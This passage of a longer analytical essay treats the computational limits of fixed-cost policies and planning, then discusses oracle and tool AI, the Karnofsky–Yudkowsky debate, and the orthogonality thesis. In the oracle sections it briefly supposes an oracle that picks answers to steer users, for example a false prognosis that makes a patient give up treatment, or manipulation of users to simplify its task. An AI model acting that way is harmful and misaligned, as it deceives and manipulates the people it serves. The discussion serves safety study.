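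Without a checker, more computation helps on questions that the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) cites experiments in which additional calls to a model improved its results on tasks within its ability but could worsen them on harder ones.

A problem has a generation–verification gap if checking an answer is easier than producing one. Many planning problems have this gap. A program can check a 1,000-step plan by going through the steps once and testing whether each action is permitted and whether the last state satisfies the goal. But to find the plan, it may have to consider an enormous number of alternatives.

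The gap can also help in training. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, compares two ways to train a language model on people's preferences between summaries. One directly trains the model to favor the preferred summaries. The other first trains a separate scorer on the same preferences. The model then writes 25 summaries of each text, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones are used to train it.

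The scorer adds no information about what people prefer, so in theory training with it should have no advantage over direct training when both networks can represent the same preferences. In practice, training with the scorer gave better results. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, GPT-4o chose the model's summaries over human-written ones in 49.7 percent of cases after direct training and 56.1 percent after training with the scorer. For a model twice as large, the figures were 54.9 and 60.8 percent.

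The paper's explanation is that a simple rule for recognizing good summaries is easier to learn from limited data than a rule for writing them. Once the scorer has learned the simple rule, training only needs to consider ways of writing that score well. The experiments give this explanation some support but do not rule out every alternative. If it is correct, checking during training can improve a fixed-cost policy too, because the trained model answers without the scorer.

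A checker must be very accurate when correct answers are rare. If 1 percent of a model's attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of these but also 1 percent of the wrong ones, then about half of the accepted answers are wrong. More attempts produce more accepted answers without changing this proportion.

Some answers about the same puzzle are also much harder to check than others. A program can quickly test whether a Blocksworld plan works, but nobody knows a fast general way to test whether it is the shortest, or whether a planning problem has no solution. If a model returns only a first move, the checker has to determine whether the goal is still reachable, which can be as hard as planning from the start.

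## Which what-to-do questions need computation at the time of asking

Questions about the same puzzle can differ greatly in difficulty. In Blocksworld, for example, finding a plan is easy, but finding a shortest one is NP-hard. Whether a fixed-cost policy can answer a question therefore depends on the exact task, including whether the rules come with the question, whether any adequate plan will do, whether the policy must be right in every case, and whether the answer depends on facts that can be learned only by acting.

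### Rules known in training or supplied with the question

Suppose a city has 1,000 junctions and 1,500 roads, and a driver asks which way to turn first to reach an address. If the map never changes, a table with 999,000 rows, one for each pair of start and destination, is enough to answer every query. If any ten roads may have closed this morning, there are about $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ possible maps, and no table can cover them all.

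A prepared method, such as a standard route-finding program, can still find a route when roads are closed. The program marks the junctions in order of their distance from the start and looks at each road at most twice, so the closures add no work. A stored method can therefore handle new facts about a familiar kind of domain, even though a stored answer cannot.

Entirely new rules are harder for a policy to handle. A STRIPS description can encode any problem in PSPACE, so a policy that handles every such description must handle the hardest ones too. But a question can be hard even when the rules are known in advance. Jonsson and Bäckström's 3SAT domain has the same rules for every formula of a given size, yet it probably has no small, fast policy.

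### Any adequate plan or the best one

In the sliding-tile puzzle, numbered tiles fill all but one square of an $n \times n$ board. A move slides a neighboring tile into the empty square, and the goal is to put the tiles in order.

A simple routine solves any solvable board by filling the rows from the top, one tile at a time. To shift a tile by one square, it moves the empty square to the tile's next position and then slides the tile into it. This takes at most five moves once the empty square is next to the tile. The last tile of each row and the last two rows need short fixed maneuvers. There are $n^2 - 1$ tiles, and each travels at most about $2n$ squares, so the number of moves grows only as $n^3$. A 10×10 board has about $4.7 \times 10^{157}$ solvable arrangements, but the routine solves any of them in roughly 10,000 moves or fewer.

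Finding a *shortest* solution is NP-hard, as Daniel Ratner and Manfred Warmuth proved. The argument about advice extends this result to policies prepared for a single board size. If a small, fast policy always played a shortest solution, counting its moves would reveal whether an arrangement has a solution of at most $k$ moves. The count would be quick, because a shortest solution never has more moves than the routine's. With one fixed goal for each board size, the policy would again be polynomial advice for an NP-complete problem. (Renaming the tiles turns any other target into the ordered one, except for the location of the empty square, which adds only $n^2$ cases.)

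For small sliding-tile puzzles, a table can store the best move for every solvable arrangement. The 4×4 board has about $10^{13}$ such arrangements, and two bits are enough to record the direction of the best move in each, so the table takes up 2.6 terabytes. A table for the 5×5 board would take up about two trillion terabytes. Ratner and Warmuth also sketched a fast method that finds solutions at most a constant factor longer than the shortest, so the difficulty comes from requiring the shortest solution.

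### Every case or the usual ones

A depot has to load 60 parcels into 20 vans without exceeding any van's weight limit. There are $20^{60}$, or about $10^{78}$, ways to distribute the parcels. Deciding whether any of them stays within the limits is NP-complete in general, even if all weights are small whole numbers.

On most days, however, the vans may have room to spare. Suppose no parcel weighs more than 20 kilograms, and each van can carry at least 20 kilograms more than the average load. The depot can then put each parcel into whichever van has the lightest load at that moment, without searching through possible arrangements. The lightest load is never more than the average, so that van stays within its limit after the parcel goes in.

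Without the spare room, the rule can fail even with five parcels. Suppose two vans can each carry 6 kilograms, and the parcels weigh 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 kilograms, taken in that order. The rule puts one 3-kilogram parcel in each van and ends up with 7 kilograms in one of them. Both vans would have stayed within the limit if one had carried the two heavy parcels and the other the three light ones. If such days are rare, a depot may accept the failures or run a search only when the rule fails.

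Knowing the distribution helps only if its typical cases are easy. Cryptographers choose keys at random because they believe a random key is hard to find. The distribution also has to stay the same. An opponent who can choose the queries can look for the policy's rare failures, as the adversary did against KataGo.

### Facts that only acting reveals

A cable has 1,024 segments, one of which is broken. A technician can attach a meter at any joint and learn whether the break is to the left or right. No amount of computation can identify the broken segment before the first measurement, because all 1,024 possibilities fit the known facts equally well.

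The technician can still plan the whole strategy in advance: measure in the middle of the stretch that may contain the break, keep the half that contains it, and repeat. Ten measurements are always enough. A fixed-cost policy can carry out this strategy if it receives the two ends of the remaining stretch as input. Choosing each measurement takes very little computation, but it depends on the results of the earlier ones.

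Hidden facts can also make it difficult to choose what to measure. If each test checks an arbitrary subset of the segments, finding the strategy with the fewest tests on average is NP-hard.

### What can be prepared in advance

The table combines the first three tests. Its verdicts apply to families of policies whose size and running time grow polynomially with problem size. "New" means the rules come with the question.

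| Rules | Plan | Cases | Can the answer be prepared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Any | Usual | Yes for vans with spare room; undecided in general |
| Known | Any | All | Yes for sliding tiles; probably not for the 3SAT domain |
| Known | Best | Usual | Undecided in general |
| Known | Best | All | Yes for the Towers of Hanoi; probably not for sliding tiles |
| New | Any | Usual | Undecided in general |
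| New | Any | All | Yes for road maps; probably not for STRIPS |
| New | Best | Usual | Undecided in general |
| New | Best | All | Yes for road maps; probably not for STRIPS |

A task never gets easier when it involves new rules instead of known ones, the best plan instead of any plan, or all cases instead of the usual ones, because a policy that meets the stricter demand also meets the milder one. Whether the usual cases need computation at the time of asking remains open, because the worst-case theorems do not cover them. In experiments, chess networks and language models often did well on such cases but still made mistakes.

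If an agent can learn some of the facts only by acting, nobody can prepare the final answer in advance. The verdicts then apply to the choice of the next action, given everything the agent has observed so far.

For a driver with forty deliveries and a map of this morning's road closures, the computation needed depends on the question. If any order will do, a route-finding program can find the way from each address to the next. If the driver wants the shortest tour, there are $40!$, or about $8 \times 10^{47}$, possible orders, and the problem is NP-hard in general. With strict delivery times, even finding a tour that meets them is NP-hard. If the driver learns of a closure only on reaching it, no computation at the depot can take it into account, though a policy can specify a detour for when that happens.

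### More steps or a search

A question can need more computation than a fixed-cost policy performs simply because the known procedure for answering it has too many steps. In long multiplication, for example, each step follows from the previous ones, and doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the work. A search also has many steps, but it discards most of its intermediate results, and each further choice can multiply the number of candidates.

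Looped layers or a chain of thought can give a model the extra steps it needs to carry out a known procedure, but a polynomial number of extra steps is probably not enough to solve the hardest cases of an NP-hard search problem.

A question can have a huge number of candidate answers and still not need a search. Suppose 20 workers have to cover 20 shifts, and each worker can do only some of them. There are $20!$, or about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, candidate assignments. But a well-known method assigns the workers one at a time, and if all of a worker's possible shifts are taken, it looks for a chain of swaps that frees one. Finding a chain requires checking each of the 400 pairs of worker and shift at most once, so the whole assignment takes about 8,000 checks. Nobody knows a method this fast for packing the vans. But unless a hardness proof supports the claim that a question needs a search,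 it may seem to need one only because no one has found a faster procedure yet.

### Calling a fixed-cost policy in a loop

A policy that costs little per call can do unlimited work if a program calls it repeatedly and gives it a memory to write to. Let the policy receive the situation $s$ and its current notes $m_t$, and return an output $a_t$ and new notes:

$$(s, m_t) \mapsto (a_t, m_{t+1}).$$

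The output is either an action or a request for another call.

Suppose the task is to divide ten parcels between two vans. The notes are ten binary digits, one for each parcel, with 0 for the left van and 1 for the right. On each call, the policy checks the total weight in each van against its limit. If the loading fits, the policy returns it. Otherwise, it treats the ten digits as a number, adds one and requests another call. Every call takes the same amount of computation, yet the loop can try every loading within 1,024 calls. With 60 parcels and 20 vans, the same method could take about $10^{78}$ calls.

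The policy and the loop together are no longer a fixed-cost policy, because the deliberation takes place in the loop. The exception, as with looped layers, is when the designer sets the number of calls in advance for each input length. The hardness theorems then apply if the total computation across all calls is polynomial.

The size of the memory also limits deliberation. If the situation does not change, a deterministic policy that returns to the same notes will repeat the same calls forever. With $b$ bits of notes, it must therefore answer within $2^b$ calls or never answer.

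An agent can store information in its surroundings instead of in memory. For example, an explorer who drops pebbles in a maze can use them to avoid repeating a path, even with no memory of the route. In Jonsson and Bäckström's domain, an agent cannot do this for long, because every run ends after polynomially many actions.

### Where an oracle or a tool does its planning

An AI system that only answers questions may still have to plan. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. They expect even this kind of system to be difficult to control, and examine several methods of controlling it.

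An oracle can plan in two ways. If the user asks how to reach a goal, the system may search for a plan to put in its answer. It may also plan the answer's effect by predicting what the user will do after each possible reply and choosing the reply with the preferred result. A system can do the first without the second. For example, a route planner compares roads but doesn't consider how the driver will react to the map.

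In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) of the charity evaluator GiveWell relied on this difference when he criticized an organization that studied the risks of advanced AI. He wanted developers to build "tools" like Google Maps instead of "agents". In his account, both first calculate which action $A$ would maximize a parameter $P$, given a data set $D$. An agent then executes $A$, while a tool reports $A$ to the user, along with the likely intermediate results of $A$ and the other actions that scored well. He objected that *Thinking inside the box* seemed to assume an agent trapped in a box, with a drive of its own.

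When a user asks a question, Karnofsky's tool plans its answer and leaves the decision to the user. He suspected, without being highly confident, that intelligence inherently involves listing possible actions and scoring them in separate steps before acting. A fixed-cost policy need not do this. A chess network that evaluates the position after every legal move can display a list of scores, but one that outputs only a move may not have computed any prediction it could report. A developer can stop such a policy from acting by printing its move instead of playing it, but the user then lacks the explanation that was supposed to make the tool safe.

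Karnofsky also considered questions that require more data. His tool treats $D$ as fixed, but if more data would help, it can explain which data to collect and why. For the broken cable, it would propose a measurement, the technician would take it, and the next question would include the result. Such a tool can reach the answer even if each reply uses a fixed amount of computation, because the exchange with the user provides the loop and the memory.

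Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that the calculation in Karnofsky's first step hides most of the difficulty. Google Maps cannot score every possible route. A standard alternative, A* search, extends the partial route $x$ with the lowest value of

$$g(x) + w\,h(x),$$

where $g(x)$ is the cost so far and $h(x)$ an estimate of the remaining cost. If $h$ never overestimates and $w = 1$, the search finds a cheapest route. A larger $w$ usually makes it faster, but the route may cost up to $w$ times the minimum. With $w = 1.5$, a driver whose fastest route takes 60 minutes could get one that takes 90. The answer therefore depends on the search method as well as on the parameter the user chose.

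Yudkowsky expected a powerful oracle to need new methods too. He recalled that people took 15 years to prove that some position of Rubik's Cube requires at least 20 moves, and another 15 to develop an algorithm that solves every position in at most 20. He concluded that an oracle that improves on human solutions must be able to do original research and write its own code. This is a good argument that someone or something must do the research, but not that it must happen after the question arrives, since an existing algorithm can serve every later query.

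Yudkowsky also warned that a system might choose answers for their effect on the user's behavior. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the system is built to favor predictions that prove accurate at a low cost. It might tell the patient that death is certain, and the prediction would come true if the patient then gave up on treatment. Karnofsky's design prevents this as long as $P$ scores only the plan and the display step doesn't optimize anything. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could specify a useful explanation so simply, because the full reason for a chess program's move may be a tree of billions of positions.

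The AI Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* describes an argument that an oracle's beliefs involve optimization. Many beliefs are possible but few are correct, so any system with correct beliefs must have some process that selects them. For a fixed-cost oracle, this selection may have happened entirely in training, so the argument shows only that it happened at some point. Showing that the oracle also plans the effects of its answers would require evidence that its training rewarded those effects.

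*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists ways an oracle could make its own task easier, such as manipulating users into asking simpler questions or making the world more predictable. A policy can do this without searching at runtime if training rewarded answers that had those consequences. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) questions the usual picture of a superintelligent system as a single agent pursuing its own utility, and proposes comprehensive AI services instead. In such an arrangement, one service could search for plans while others check them or carry them out, which would spread the deliberation across exchanges between services.

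### From an oracle to an agent

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong argues that anyone with an oracle can use it to build an agent for almost any goal. He connects the oracle to a human-level AI with a goal $G$. The AI queries the oracle about the results of various actions, then takes the one whose predicted result best achieves $G$. Together they form a superintelligent agent for $G$, although the oracle itself does not have that goal.

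The argument supports the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) introduced the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. In Armstrong's version, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

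How much the oracle contributes depends on the questions it can answer. If it can only predict whether a proposed loading of the 20 vans will respect the limits, the attached AI has to propose the loadings itself and may need up to $10^{78}$ questions. If the oracle can also tell whether *any* acceptable loading puts the first parcel into the first van, the AI can settle the parcels one at a time, asking about each van in turn, and needs at most 1,200 questions. The oracle then does most of the planning, and the questions it answers are NP-hard.

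If the oracle can return a plan for reaching $G$, the other component has almost no planning left to do. A short program can query the oracle for a plan, execute it, and query again only when something unexpected happens.

A program that executes an oracle's answers can pursue any goal the oracle can plan for, provided that the actions are available and each answer arrives in time. This holds even when the oracle's computation is limited, including when it uses a fixed amount of computation for each answer. For example, a network that answers ordinary questions about routes in one pass becomes a driving agent when its answers control a car.

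The limit restricts which oracles can exist, even among those that only predict consequences, because a user can ask what a program will print after running for a trillion years. The time hierarchy theorem implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can answer all questions of this kind correctly. A fast oracle must therefore sometimes be wrong or decline to answer, and an agent built from it has the same gaps.

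### Goals that no one can work out how to reach

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* includes a computational condition in the thesis itself. In its strong form, an agent that pursues a goal faces no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. If people could find a way to make many paperclips when paid to, an agent that simply wants paperclips could find one too.

His example of an intractable goal is to make the SHA-512 hash of a complete description of the universe equal zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a function that turns any data into 512 bits that look random. People couldn't work out how to achieve this goal however much they were paid, so the thesis doesn't imply that there could be an agent that does it well.

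Yudkowsky's condition excludes more goals than Armstrong's requirement of feasible complexity. Armstrong's requirement excludes a goal whose description would take five planets' worth of material, or one that an agent needs twenty years to check. Yudkowsky's condition also excludes goals that are easy to describe and check but apparently impossible to reach, such as writing a text whose SHA-512 hash is zero. A computer can check a text in a fraction of a second, but if the hash function behaves randomly, finding such a text takes about $2^{512}$, or $10^{154}$, attempts.

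Yudkowsky counts only the search for external actions when judging whether a goal is tractable. If an agent had special trouble preserving its goal or building successors that share it, that trouble would be evidence against the thesis and could not be dismissed as intractability.

Most hardness results about optimal plans have little bearing on this condition, because Yudkowsky asks only for a policy with a *high* number of paperclips. Arranging a factory to make as many paperclips as possible may be NP-hard, but an agent that falls 5 percent short of the maximum still makes many. Hardness results matter more for goals without partial success, such as the zero hash or a plan in the 3SAT domain.

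A fixed-cost design can also make it harder to change a system's goal. In a tree search, a programmer can replace the scoring function and leave the rest unchanged. A chess policy trained to win may have no separate part that represents winning, so making it play to lose may require new training. Armstrong finds it implausible that planning ability would be available only for certain goals. That intuition is sound for a search with a replaceable scoring function but can fail for a policy trained on one goal.

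The thesis claims only that some suitable design exists, so this does not refute it. Yudkowsky grants that particular designs can be incompatible with particular goals. A reply to the post *orthogonality is expensive* likewise distinguishes the claim that some possible AI could have any given goal from the assumption that developers can cleanly separate goals from intelligence. Bostrom adds in a note that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible but not easy to build in practice.

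Armstrong also imagines a being with unlimited computing power that designs an AI to pursue a goal in our world as effectively as possible. The theorems about P/poly apply to this designer too, because they allow unlimited preparation. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, the designer could not build small, fast policies that solve every solvable case in the 3SAT domain. It could still build a machine that searches for as long as each case requires.
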